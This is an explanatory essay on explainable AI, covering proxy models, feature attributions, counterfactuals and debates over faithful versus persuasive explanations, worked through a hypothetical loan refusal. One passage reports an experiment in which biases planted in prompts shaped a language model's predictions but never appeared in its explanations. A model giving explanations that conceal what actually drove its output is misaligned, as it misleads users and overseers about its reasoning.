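# Explainable AI: sociotechnical approaches and the trade-off between interpretable and complete explanations

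## What explainable AI is, and what interpretability and completeness mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a person can understand, of some aspect of how a machine-learning model reasons, functions or behaves. Machine-learning models are hard to explain because they get their settings from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. MYCIN, a medical research program of the early 1970s, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A neural network instead has millions of numbers that were adjusted during training. Its developers can inspect every number and still not learn why the network gave one answer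 rather than another, so it is often called a "black box".

People want explanations of AI systems for different reasons. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt lists developers looking for faults, professionals who work alongside a system, regulators who audit it, and people affected by its decisions. He also warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions. "Completeness" is especially unclear, with at least four meanings in use.

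### A refused loan

A hypothetical bank uses a model to score loan applicants by their estimated probability of repaying, and it lends to those who score 0.70 or above. One applicant scores 0.55, so the bank refuses her and gives "income too low" as the only reason.

A typical applicant scores 0.74. The refused applicant differs only in her lower income and larger debt. She would score 0.63 with a typical income and her own debt, and 0.60 with her own income and a typical debt.

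The bank's reason is true, because her income did lower her score. She learns that it counted against her, but not that her debt did too, or that she would still have been refused, with a score of 0.63, if her income had been typical. She also cannot tell how low is too low. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) points to the risk that people infer incorrect things that an explanation never conveyed. She might wrongly infer, for example, that she would get the loan if she earned a typical income.

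The explanation also omits who set the threshold at 0.70, what past lending the model was trained on, and whether staff can overrule the score, all of which lie outside the model. Mittelstadt treats these as questions of transparency, which concerns a system's design, testing and governance, and reserves "interpretability" for how the model itself works and behaves.

### The main forms of explanation

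**Local proxy models.** A proxy model is a simpler model that imitates a complex one and is used to explain what it does. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a proxy around one decision at a time. For the loan, LIME would first rewrite the application as a short list of readable yes-or-no components, such as "income under 30,000" and "debt over 10,000". It would then make several thousand variants by switching components off at random, run the bank's model on each one and record the scores. Finally, it would fit a weighted sum of a limited number of components to those scores, counting variants closer to the real application more heavily, and display the weights. If the limit were one component, the refused applicant would probably see only income.

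In symbols, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). L is the mismatch between *g* and the original model *f*, π is the weighting that makes nearby variants count for more, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. A proxy's fidelity is its measured match with the original, for example the share of inputs on which both give the same output. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the balance between L and Ω as a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. They concede that a proxy that fits near one application may be false for another, and that no weighted sum will match a model whose behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the application. They also concede that the components may be unable to express the explanation. For example, no list of present and absent image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME can still reveal faults.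 One of their text classifiers separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

**Feature attributions.** A feature attribution gives each input a number, its share of the credit or blame for one output. The best-known method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from a base value, the model's average output before anyone knows anything about the applicant. It then reveals her details one at a time and records how the expected score moves. When inputs interact, the size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. If the typical applicant stands in for the average one, the loan case has only two orders that matter:

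| Order in which details come in | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Debt, then income | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Average | −0.11 | −0.08 |

The base value plus the two averages gives her score: 0.74 − 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.55. The general formula for input *i* among *M* inputs is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

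Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only this one meets three conditions: the numbers sum to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's share never shrinks when the model changes to rely on it more. Exact calculation requires a lot of computation because each extra input doubles the number of sets. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge it generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. Practical tools sample the orders or, for models made of decision trees, use the trees' structure.

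For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which shades each region by how much it mattered to the model's output. One way to make the map is to cover a patch of the image, rerun the model and measure how much the output changes, a method called occlusion. A quicker way is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. But the gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. If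 the bank's model read scanned payslips, a saliency map might highlight the salary figure. The applicant would then know which part of the payslip the model was sensitive to, but not what salary would have been enough.

**Extracted decision trees.** A proxy can also cover the whole model. The bank could run its model on 100,000 past applications and train a small decision tree to reproduce the model's decisions. The tree has to be trained on those decisions rather than on customers' actual repayments because its purpose is to describe the model. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) did this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* for a music recommender that combined the votes of 100 trees. They trained a single tree on the combined votes and showed it to people. Other methods use the internal structure of a neural network. DeepRED, for instance, works through the network's hidden layers,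 removes unneeded inputs and assembles a tree. According to *Explaining Explanations*, a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), DeepRED's trees follow the network closely but can be very large, and building them takes a lot of time and memory.

Developers can train a system to explain its own answers in text, using large collections of explanations that people have written. Gilpin and colleagues describe one such system, which answers questions about images and writes its explanation after making the decision, with the decision as an input. Chatbots also produce explanations in text when users ask them "why?". An explanation can be fluent and sensible without matching the computation behind the decision, so being readable isn't evidence that it is true.

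### Post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models

All of these are post-hoc explanations, added to a model that wasn't built to be understood. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough to read directly. For example, the bank could use a scorecard that adds points for the applicant's income band, subtracts points for debts, and requires 60 points for a loan. A refused applicant could then check the sum herself. In the notation of Nauta and colleagues, the model and its explanation are the same function in this case. Lundberg and Lee likewise say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

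Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system computes. A proxy may be unfaithful to the model it approximates, but a scorecard avoids this problem because it is both the model and the explanation. A scorecard can still be unreadable if it is too large. Linear formulas and decision trees count as interpretable only while they stay small, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a weighted sum with thousands of terms, even when every weight is visible. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges designers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

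### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin and colleagues propose judging explanations by two properties, interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is how easily the intended reader can understand and use an explanation. It depends on that reader's knowledge, vocabulary and biases, so a description that works for a bank's engineers may confuse its customers. Completeness is how much of the system's behaviour the explanation lets a reader anticipate correctly.

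On this definition, the owner of a neural network can always give a perfectly complete explanation of it by publishing every mathematical operation and every parameter (the numbers set by training). For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, Gilpin and colleagues put this at about 5 × 10⁷ parameters, and about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one image. Printed at 50 to a page, the parameters would fill a million pages. A reader who worked through one operation per second without stopping would need more than 300 years for a single image. The explanation is therefore complete only for someone with a computer to run it. For this reason, researchers also measure simulatability, which is how well a person given the explanation can predict the system's output.

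"Income too low" is at the other extreme. Anyone can understand it, but it supports hardly any predictions. Gilpin and colleagues argue that it is difficult for an explanation to be both interpretable and complete, and they recommend that explainers offer a range of descriptions between the extremes. They also object to simplifying explanations to win trust. They take this concern from the researcher Bernease Herman, who distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the reader.

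Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems, is different from both properties. Nauta and colleagues stress that an explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model, or odd-looking but accurate. If the bank's model had penalised applicants for the hour at which they applied, a faithful explanation would have looked absurd, while the inaccurate explanation "income too low" would have looked plausible.

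### Other things called completeness

Kulesza and colleagues use "completeness" differently. They studied people's mental models, their working ideas of how a system behaves, and described explanations with two terms from formal logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which an explanation's claims are true of the system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation describes. "Coverage" is a clearer word for completeness in this sense, since an explanation can describe the whole system and still support wrong predictions. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) offers one measure of it, the number of cases to which an explanation applies divided by the total number of cases.

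The loan example shows that soundness and coverage are different properties. "Income too low" is sound, but it describes one input and one applicant. Suppose the bank published two rules extracted from the model: it lends if your income is above 30,000 and your debt is under a third of your income, and otherwise it refuses. These rules cover every application, but they are partly false, because the model has no cut-off at 30,000 and lets a long record of repayment make up for a large debt. Suppose they mispredict the model's decision in 8 applications out of 100. They still let a reader predict far more of the bank's decisions than the refusal letter does, so they are the more complete explanation in Gilpin's sense. However, an applicant can't tell whether the rules are wrong about her own application, a risk the letter does not carry.

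In the mathematics of feature attribution, completeness is an axiom requiring the features' contributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues adopted it as a check that an attribution is reasonably comprehensive, and Sarpong and Commey list "efficiency" and "local accuracy" as other names for the same rule. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the contributions as "a complete account of function change".

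Contributions that add up to the right total do not necessarily help anyone predict what the model will do. The refused applicant's contributions, −0.11 for income and −0.08 for debt, account exactly for the 0.19 by which she falls short of the typical score. If she reads −0.11 as the effect of her income alone, she will expect a typical income to raise her score to 0.66, but the model would give her 0.63. The contributions also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey demonstrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, while with a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. Similarly, if the bank compares the applicant with somebody who has her income and a typical debt, debt accounts for the whole shortfall of 0.05 and income for none of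 it, so the explanation no longer includes "income too low".

According to Mittelstadt, some philosophers of science consider an explanation complete only if it gives the full causal history of an event. By this even stricter standard, every method described here is partial, because none explains how the bank collected its data or why it chose to base its lending on scores.

Researchers disagree about what to do when an explanation cannot be both readable and complete. Some hold that it must above all be true to the system, even if that makes it harder to read. Others judge an explanation by whether the person who receives it can understand it and act on it. Those who take the sociotechnical view see the model as one part of a larger system of people, tasks, rules and organisations, and hold that what an explanation must do depends on this larger system.

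## The case for putting accuracy before persuasion

People who put accuracy first hold that an explanation should describe how a system works, even if readers then trust the system less. Herman (2017) set out an early version of this view in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, a short position paper that reports no experiments. She worries that researchers who judge explanations by people's reactions will gradually and unintentionally stop producing accurate ones.

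### Descriptive and persuasive strategies

Herman distinguishes between descriptive and persuasive strategies for producing explanations. A strategy includes a "vehicle", the format of the explanation (such as a decision tree fewer than ten levels deep), and an objective, the quantity that a computer minimises when it fits the explanation to the model. A descriptive strategy produces the most faithful explanation that the vehicle allows, while a persuasive strategy produces a less faithful one.

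Suppose the bank explains its decision in a letter with room for one reason. For the refused applicant, a descriptive letter would name income, because a typical income would raise her score by 0.08 and a typical debt would raise it by only 0.05. If the bank had noticed that customers complain less when a letter cites their debt, it might name debt instead. That persuasive letter would also be true, since her debt did lower her score. So checking letters for false statements is not enough to tell descriptive ones from persuasive ones.

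Herman doesn't treat persuasion as always wrong. She counts trust and understanding among the ethical reasons for explaining a model, and accepts that researchers often have to simplify explanations so that people can follow them. But descriptive explanations serve transparency best, and she wants researchers to control how much transparency they give up.

The distinction also applies to chatbots. According to *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024), most work on feature attribution aims at description, while researchers often interpret free-text explanations as persuasive because their goal is plausibility. The paper also cites an experiment in which biases planted in the prompts affected a model's predictions but never appeared in its explanations.

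### How human ratings could favour persuasive methods

Herman first points out that researchers mostly design explanation methods to limit complexity, for example by capping the number of terms in LIME's weighted sum. But they test the methods on people, who respond to much more than length. A method can therefore score well for qualities that its designers never chose and may not have noticed.

One such quality is agreement with what the reader already believes. Herman cites studies in which people understood and trusted models more when the models matched their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, she argues, past some point an explanation scores better on the tests by matching the reader's mistake, even as it becomes less faithful or more complicated. Her concern is broader than Gilpin and colleagues' summary of it as a bias towards simpler descriptions, since a long explanation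 can also confirm what a reader believes.

Psychologists have found similar preferences outside AI. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites work by Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that were simple, general and consistent with their beliefs. They chose a single cause over a combination of causes even when the combination was more probable. Another psychologist, Koehler, found that merely giving people an explanation for a claim made them think the claim more likely to be true.

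Ranking methods by customer ratings can also affect which ones get published. Suppose income was the largest factor in 60 of the bank's last 100 refusals, and debt in the other 40. Method A names income every time, so it is right in 60 cases. Method B correctly identifies the largest factor in all 100. If customers already believe that banks care mainly about income, they may still find Method A's letters more convincing. A researcher who ranks the methods by customer ratings will then publish Method A, and others will copy it because it has the best published score. Herman expects this selection to repeat as the field matures, making methods fit human biases more and more closely. She calls the problem "implicit human cognitive bias".

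Collecting more ratings would not fix this. The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed pooling evaluation results to look for common factors behind successful explanations. Herman thinks this analysis is worth doing but warns that its results will be biased unless the pool is balanced across formats, applications and measures of performance. She also does not think it would give researchers fine control over how much accuracy they trade for interpretability.

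She also explains why the problem is worse here than in a field such as machine translation, which also judges its systems by human standards. A translation system succeeds if it performs as well as a person, so a bias towards human performance does little harm. But an explanation has to match a model, which may work in ways no person would expect.

The psychological part of this argument has better support than the part about publishing. Herman says the drift will happen if human traits predict ratings, but she doesn't measure it in the published literature. Six years later, Freiesleben and König (2023) described something much like it in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*. They complain that many papers promote a method by showing that it highlights the parts of an image that a person would look at, and that researchers "(over-)fit explanation techniques to human intuition". They chose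 not to name the papers, so we have the testimony of two experienced researchers but no count of how many papers do this.

Freiesleben and König think the mistake comes from confusing explanation with justification. A justification gives good reasons for a decision, whereas an explanation gives the actual reasons. They concede that people often justify their own actions without knowing why they acted, but they want a higher standard for AI. Gilpin and colleagues found that some published methods openly offer justifications that don't represent the system's decision process, in order to build trust. They also point out that ratings of how reasonable an explanation seems are ambiguous. A low rating may mean that the system reasoned badly or that the explanation misdescribed its reasoning, and an unfaithful explanation can make a system with unreasonable rules look sensible.

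### Two remedies

Herman offers two ways to keep human testing without letting it decide how faithful explanations are.

Researchers first produce a fully descriptive explanation, simplified only by putting it into readable terms, and then adapt it to its audience. In Herman's example, a standard algorithm produces a decision tree of depth 40, which means a reader may have to follow 40 questions to reach an answer. Researchers assume this is too much for anyone to understand, so they remove everything below depth 10.

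The first stage needs no human raters, because a computer can compare the tree with the model. That makes research cheaper and stops readers' preferences from influencing the description. The bank could also calculate how much accuracy it lost by shortening the tree. If the full tree matched the model on 97 of 100 applications and the shortened tree on 90, the bank would have lost 7 correct predictions per 100. Human raters can still reward flattery at the second stage, but the bank would have the full tree to compare the result with.

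**Put the reader's traits into the objective.** If readers' biases are going to influence explanations anyway, researchers can write them into the formula, where everyone can see them. Herman's example is "user conviction", the tendency of a person or group to trust their own judgement over the explanation. She represents it with the term

Cᵤₛₑᵣ Σᵢ (yᵤₛₑᵣ(xᵢ) − ŷₑₓₚₗ(xᵢ))²

Here xᵢ is one input, such as a loan application. The user expects the output yᵤₛₑᵣ(xᵢ), and the explanation predicts ŷₑₓₚₗ(xᵢ). The sum adds the squared differences between these two outputs over all the inputs. Cᵤₛₑᵣ is the user's conviction, which ranges from 0, where the user's expectations have no influence, to 1, where they have the most. Developers would add this term to an ordinary measure of the explanation's error, such as the squared difference between its predictions and the model's outputs.

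The refused applicant scored 0.55, but she might have expected 0.90. If the explanation could give any value for her application, the combined formula would be smallest at (0.55 + 0.90C) / (1 + C), where C is her conviction. When C is 0, the explanation gives her true score of 0.55. When C is 0.5 it gives 0.67, and when C is 1 it gives 0.725. The last figure is above the bank's threshold of 0.70, so the explanation would predict a loan for someone the bank had refused. The formula doesn't prevent this distortion, but an auditor could read off the value of C and ask the bank to lower it.

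Herman concedes three drawbacks. Any relevant trait that developers leave out of the formula will keep biasing explanations unnoticed, and the relevant traits may differ between applications. Finding out what users know and expect is expensive, and the result is always incomplete. Finally, an objective with several competing goals is harder to optimise, which may make it difficult to fit reasonable explanations. User conviction is especially hard to account for because it varies from person to person and depends on knowing each user's expectations. Describing first and simplifying afterwards is more practical, since it only requires developers to keep and test the full version.

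### When simplifying is unethical

Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify the description of a complex system in order to increase trust if users cannot understand the description's limitations. It is worse, they add, to optimise the explanation to hide the system's undesirable attributes. They consider such explanations inherently misleading and warn that a user may "justifiably" reach dangerous conclusions from them. "Justifiably" implies that the blame lies with whoever wrote the explanation, because the user reasoned correctly from it.

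The rule permits simplified explanations as long as readers can understand their limits. It mentions only simplifications meant to increase trust, but a bank that shortened its letters to save paper could mislead customers just as badly. The harms also go beyond excessive trust. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that a convincing but poorly chosen explanation can lead people to follow flawed outputs, and that an unfaithful or overly complex one can lead them to reject good outputs.

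In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compare simplified models of AI systems with Newtonian physics, which works well for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. They argue that a person who relies on such an approximation has to know where it is accurate, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. For someone who doesn't, they write, it is "at best... not comprehensible, and at worst misleading".

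The bank's two published rules mispredict 8 applications in 100. An applicant who wants to judge whether the rules are likely to be right about her would need to know that they tend to fail for people with large debts and long records of repayment. If the bank had never checked the rules on self-employed applicants, she would need to know that too.

The two standards also differ on whether readers must actually understand an explanation's limits. Gilpin and colleagues' rule concerns what users can understand, so a clear note on the back of the letter might satisfy it. Mittelstadt and colleagues require the explainer to document the limits and the recipient to understand them, so a note that nobody reads would fail. Their standard is better for preventing harm, because an unread warning protects no one, but it would also rule out many explanations meant for the public. In 2018 Mittelstadt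 and colleagues judged that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or fully working out where those approximations hold.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ideal gas law. The law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, which is false but makes almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan attributes the law's success mainly to its audience, who generally know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Many people who receive explanations of AI systems know little about machine learning, so they depend on the explainer to tell them where an explanation is inaccurate.

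### Does every explanation persuade?

Critics of the accuracy-first view can object that all explanations leave things out. Whoever writes one chooses what to keep with a reader in mind, so there may be no line between describing and persuading. Even Freiesleben and König accept part of this. They write that a model can be as complex as its developers like, but people require explanations of it to be simple, so no explanation will be faithful to every aspect of the model. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) supports this claim with a proof that, under certain conditions, an explanation cannot be both short and completely faithful. Sullivan adds that scientists routinely use deliberate distortions, so falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad.

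Herman's own definitions are open to this objection. A vehicle can include a size limit, so the most faithful tree of depth 10 counts as descriptive. Yet she also calls limiting complexity one of the most common persuasive treatments, and in her example a tree becomes persuasive when researchers cut it from depth 40 to depth 10. The same tree could therefore count as descriptive or persuasive, depending on whether researchers set the size limit at the start or imposed it later.

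The best reply is that explainers may simplify if they measure and disclose the loss of faithfulness. Two banks could publish the same depth-10 tree, but only the first tells customers how often the tree departs from the full model and for whom. The second has either not checked or not disclosed the results, so its customers cannot judge how far to rely on the tree. This version of the accuracy-first view doesn't require a perfectly faithful explanation, and outsiders with access to the model can check whether a bank complies. Rudin would go further and avoid the loss by using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

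Disclosure can even make it acceptable to leave out the main reason for a decision. Sullivan discusses explanations that tell people what to change to get a different result. If a model refused someone mainly because of a trait she can't change, such as her gender, such advice would have to leave the trait out. Sullivan accepts the omission as long as the advice is practical and she knows it doesn't explain the decision. The same advice could conceal discrimination if it were presented as the reason for the refusal.

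The loss is hard to measure. The usual measure is fidelity, which approached 85% for the best method in one set of tests that Sullivan cites. But a proxy can match a model's outputs for different reasons. Sullivan therefore suggests removing the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model still makes the same decision. She knew of no experimental test that did this.

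The refused applicant shows why even this check may not be enough. The explanation "income too low" implies that her debt is irrelevant. It passes the check because the model still refuses her when the bank replaces her debt with a typical one, which raises her score to 0.60. "Debt too high" also passes, because she would score only 0.63 with a typical income. Each reason is sufficient for a refusal, but she can't learn from either one that fixing a single problem would still leave her without a loan. For customers who want to know what to change, the bank needs to measure how often people who follow its explanation go on to get a loan.

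Disclosing a distortion also doesn't correct it when it affects the question people are using a model to answer. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. Sullivan reports that the institute later removed the limit because it put too much of the blame on farms. Announcing the limit would not have made the model fair to farmers, since people were using it to divide the blame between farms and roads. Explainers therefore need to know how readers will use an explanation before they can decide which losses of accuracy are acceptable.

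## The case for putting the reader's understanding first

A borrower who is refused a loan could receive every parameter of the bank's model and learn nothing from it. People who put understanding first conclude that a true description of a model doesn't explain it to someone who can't understand the description. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes the correct answer to a question from a good answer for a particular audience. Philosophers call a theory of explanation pragmatic if it requires the good answer. The paper defends pragmatic theories for AI but accepts that they need a standard that isn't merely subjective, so their supporters have to specify what an explanation needs besides satisfying the reader.

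### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complains that most AI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He calls this "the inmates running the asylum", because the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He draws four findings from the literature.

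Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative that didn't happen the foil. The refused applicant probably wants to know why the bank refused her instead of lending to her. A good answer mentions both her income and her debt, since correcting only one would have left her below 0.70. But she may have a narrower question, such as why someone else got a loan and she didn't. If her sister has the same debt and got a loan, the sister's much higher income may explain the difference. If a colleague on the same salary got one, income can't explain it, and the bank has to find another reason, such as the colleague's lack of debt.

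People also rarely expect the whole cause of an event, and pick one or two causes from what may be an endless number. The causes of the refusal include the bank's threshold and the past loans in its training data, but a letter that listed every cause would be useless to the applicant. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that an informative explanation contains something people didn't already believe. If the applicant knows that her income is low, the bank may do better to mention her debt, even though it lowered her score by less. That letter would be persuasive by Herman's definition, but its purpose would be to inform her rather than placate her.

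Miller's third finding is that people care more about causes than probabilities. Truth and likelihood still matter, but a statistic doesn't satisfy people unless they also learn what causes the pattern behind it. If the bank tells the applicant that people with her income repay less often, she is likely to ask why. The bank can tell her what lowered her score, because it can change her details and rerun the model. But it may not know why low earners repay less often, because the model learned only the correlation.

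Finally, explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another and adjusts it to what they think the other believes. A form letter can't do this, but a loan officer who heard that the applicant planned to cut her debt to a typical level could warn her that this alone wouldn't get her the loan.

All four findings describe explanations between people. Miller cites the researchers de Graaf and Malle, who argue that the findings should extend to machines because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same kind of explanation from them. That is a reason to study how people explain, but it doesn't make every human preference worth satisfying. Miller says that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, and Herman's warning about human ratings rests on the same sort of psychology. The findings help the bank work out which question to answer,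 but not whether its answer is true.

### Scientific models and everyday explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues use Miller's review to argue that explainable AI has mostly failed to produce what lay people need. Proxy models such as LIME's resemble scientific models, so an expert can use one as a "do it yourself kit" for answering what-if questions. An everyday explanation instead answers one person's question about one event.

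They use an example from Miller to show why the kit is hard to use. Suppose you believe that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If you learn it has three wings, you will probably assume it lost one. If it has two, you may decide it is a fly. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can describe this reasoning, because the effect of a change depends on its size and on the number of legs. The loan model has a similar problem, since the effect of the applicant's income depends on her debt.

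Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer methods that compute a contrast directly. One of these, the "counterfactual explanation", searches for a small change to the application that would have produced a different result:

arg min_c max_λ λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

In this formula, x is the real application, c is an altered one, f(c) is the model's score for it, and T is the target score, 0.70 for the loan. The distance d(c, x) keeps the alteration small, while a large λ heavily penalizes missing the target. The bank might tell the applicant that she would have scored 0.70 with an income of 33,000 and a debt of 6,000. This explanation is short and exactly true of the model, because the bank ran the real model on the altered application. But its coverage is very low, since it describes only one alternative.

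The alternative may also be the wrong one for her. If she can't earn more, she needs to hear about a larger cut in her debt. Whoever chooses the contrast can also use it to discourage her from contesting the decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that explainers can "nudge" people this way, especially when they aim to build trust. They propose letting people question and dispute explanations, which requires the bank to keep records that an outsider can audit.

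### Gist and detail

Experimental psychology also supports the idea that readers need meaning more than mechanism. Broniatowski (2021) makes this case in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He defines an explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation as what the output means to a person with particular goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

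The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people form several mental representations of the same information at once. A verbatim representation keeps the precise details, and a gist keeps the essential meaning. A beachgoer who sees a 6.1342% chance of rain may register the number, but decides to go based on the gist that there is "essentially no chance of rain". A meteorologist who could read the forecasting model's equations might notice an approaching cold front and stay at home. Broniatowski concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to its users, who differ in skill and personality, and should give them no more detail than they need for the decision they face.

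For the refused applicant, 0.55 is the verbatim detail and "too risky" is one possible gist. If she is deciding whether to apply again, a better gist is "you would have to improve both your income and your debt". This is hardly longer than "income too low", which could lead her to think that a higher income alone would be enough. So a short explanation can fail because it gives the wrong gist, and adding detail wouldn't necessarily fix that.

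An applicant who is deciding whether to complain about being refused credit needs to know which factors the bank used. Broniatowski points out that US credit rules already require this. A lender that refuses someone must disclose its principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so any reasons it selects must be ones it used. His evidence comes from psychological research on how people interpret information, especially numbers. It supports designing explanations to convey the gist, but it can't show that any particular AI explanation conveys the right gist.

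### Understanding from a partly false account

Philosophers of science have traditionally required every part of an explanation to be true. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque neural network. He proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead, because people can understand something through a partly false account.

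His clearest example is a subway map. The map distorts the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels, which makes it easier to read, but it has to include the right lines, stations and intersections. The bank's explanation of its loan decisions can be judged the same way. Publishing a sharp cut-off at an income of 30,000 is an acceptable distortion because it only simplifies the gradual effect of income, but omitting debt leaves out a factor that the explanation has to include.

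Páez openly disagrees with Mittelstadt and colleagues about what follows from the resemblance between proxies and scientific models. They see it as a reason to look for other kinds of explanation, while he sees it as a point in proxies' favor because scientists gain real understanding from their models. They disagree less in practice, since Páez also wants a proxy to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent" about its limitations. He is just more hopeful that lay readers can use one if designers adapt it to their knowledge and the time they have.

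When he wrote, there was little evidence for that hope. He cites an experiment in which people did better on credit-scoring problems with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules, but the participants were 51 graduate business students, who are not typical borrowers. He also found that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with real experiments on how long people take to understand a proxy.

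### Zerilli's argument against demanding completeness

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that explainable AI is broadly right to favour interpretability over completeness. By a complete explanation he means an exhaustive account of a system's inner workings, which is not Gilpin's sense of the word. He limits his claim to explanations that help people judge whether a decision was justified. His argument has five premises:

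1. When a machine takes over a decision from a person, people should by default hold it to the standard they applied to the person.
2. People judge human decisions by stated reasons, without a full account of the decision-maker's brain.
3. Brains are as hard to follow as neural networks, so opacity alone doesn't justify a stricter standard for the machine.
4. Even without the comparison to humans, a brief explanation that lets people predict a system's behaviour is often enough for judging its decisions.
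5. Explainable AI can produce explanations like this for neural networks.

Zerilli illustrates the human standard with a council that bans tall buildings. Residents would want to hear that the council believed the ban would protect recreational facilities and wanted to protect them, not to see scans of the councillors' brains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because that makes it easier to predict. For example, you can predict a chess computer's next move more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its electric currents. Zerilli doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. For a network that assesses prisoners for parole, the equivalent of a belief would be a learned pattern such as "a serious offence and an age above 21 mean high risk".

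Zerilli's argument depends mostly on the requirement that explanations predict behaviour. The comparison with humans sets only a default, which other considerations can override, and he accepts explanations that don't mention beliefs or desires, provided they are brief and predictive. Without the requirement to predict, any brief and sensible story would be acceptable. He is therefore closer to the accuracy-first view than his conclusion suggests. He gives up a full account of how the system works but keeps much of what Gilpin and colleagues call completeness, the ability to anticipate what the system will do.

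How much completeness Zerilli keeps depends on how well an explanation has to predict decisions. He asks for accuracy "significantly better than chance" and no worse than that of the reasons people give for their own decisions, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons predict people's choices. This standard could be easy to meet. Suppose a bank approves half of its applicants. A rule that predicted the bank's decisions correctly 65% of the time would beat guessing, but it would give the wrong prediction for 35 in every 100 applicants.

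Predicting a decision correctly from a stated reason also doesn't prove that the reason was the real one. Zerilli treats the factors behind a decision as those that would let us reliably predict it again, but two factors can be correlated when the model uses only one. His example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. He says an explanation that cited race would be "in some measure misleading", though still valuable if it predicted the scores. Such an explanation would be less valuable to somebody trying to change a decision. If the bank's refusals correlated with postcodes only because poorer people live in certain areas, an applicant who moved house would still be refused. The bank could check this by changing the postcode alone and rerunning the model.

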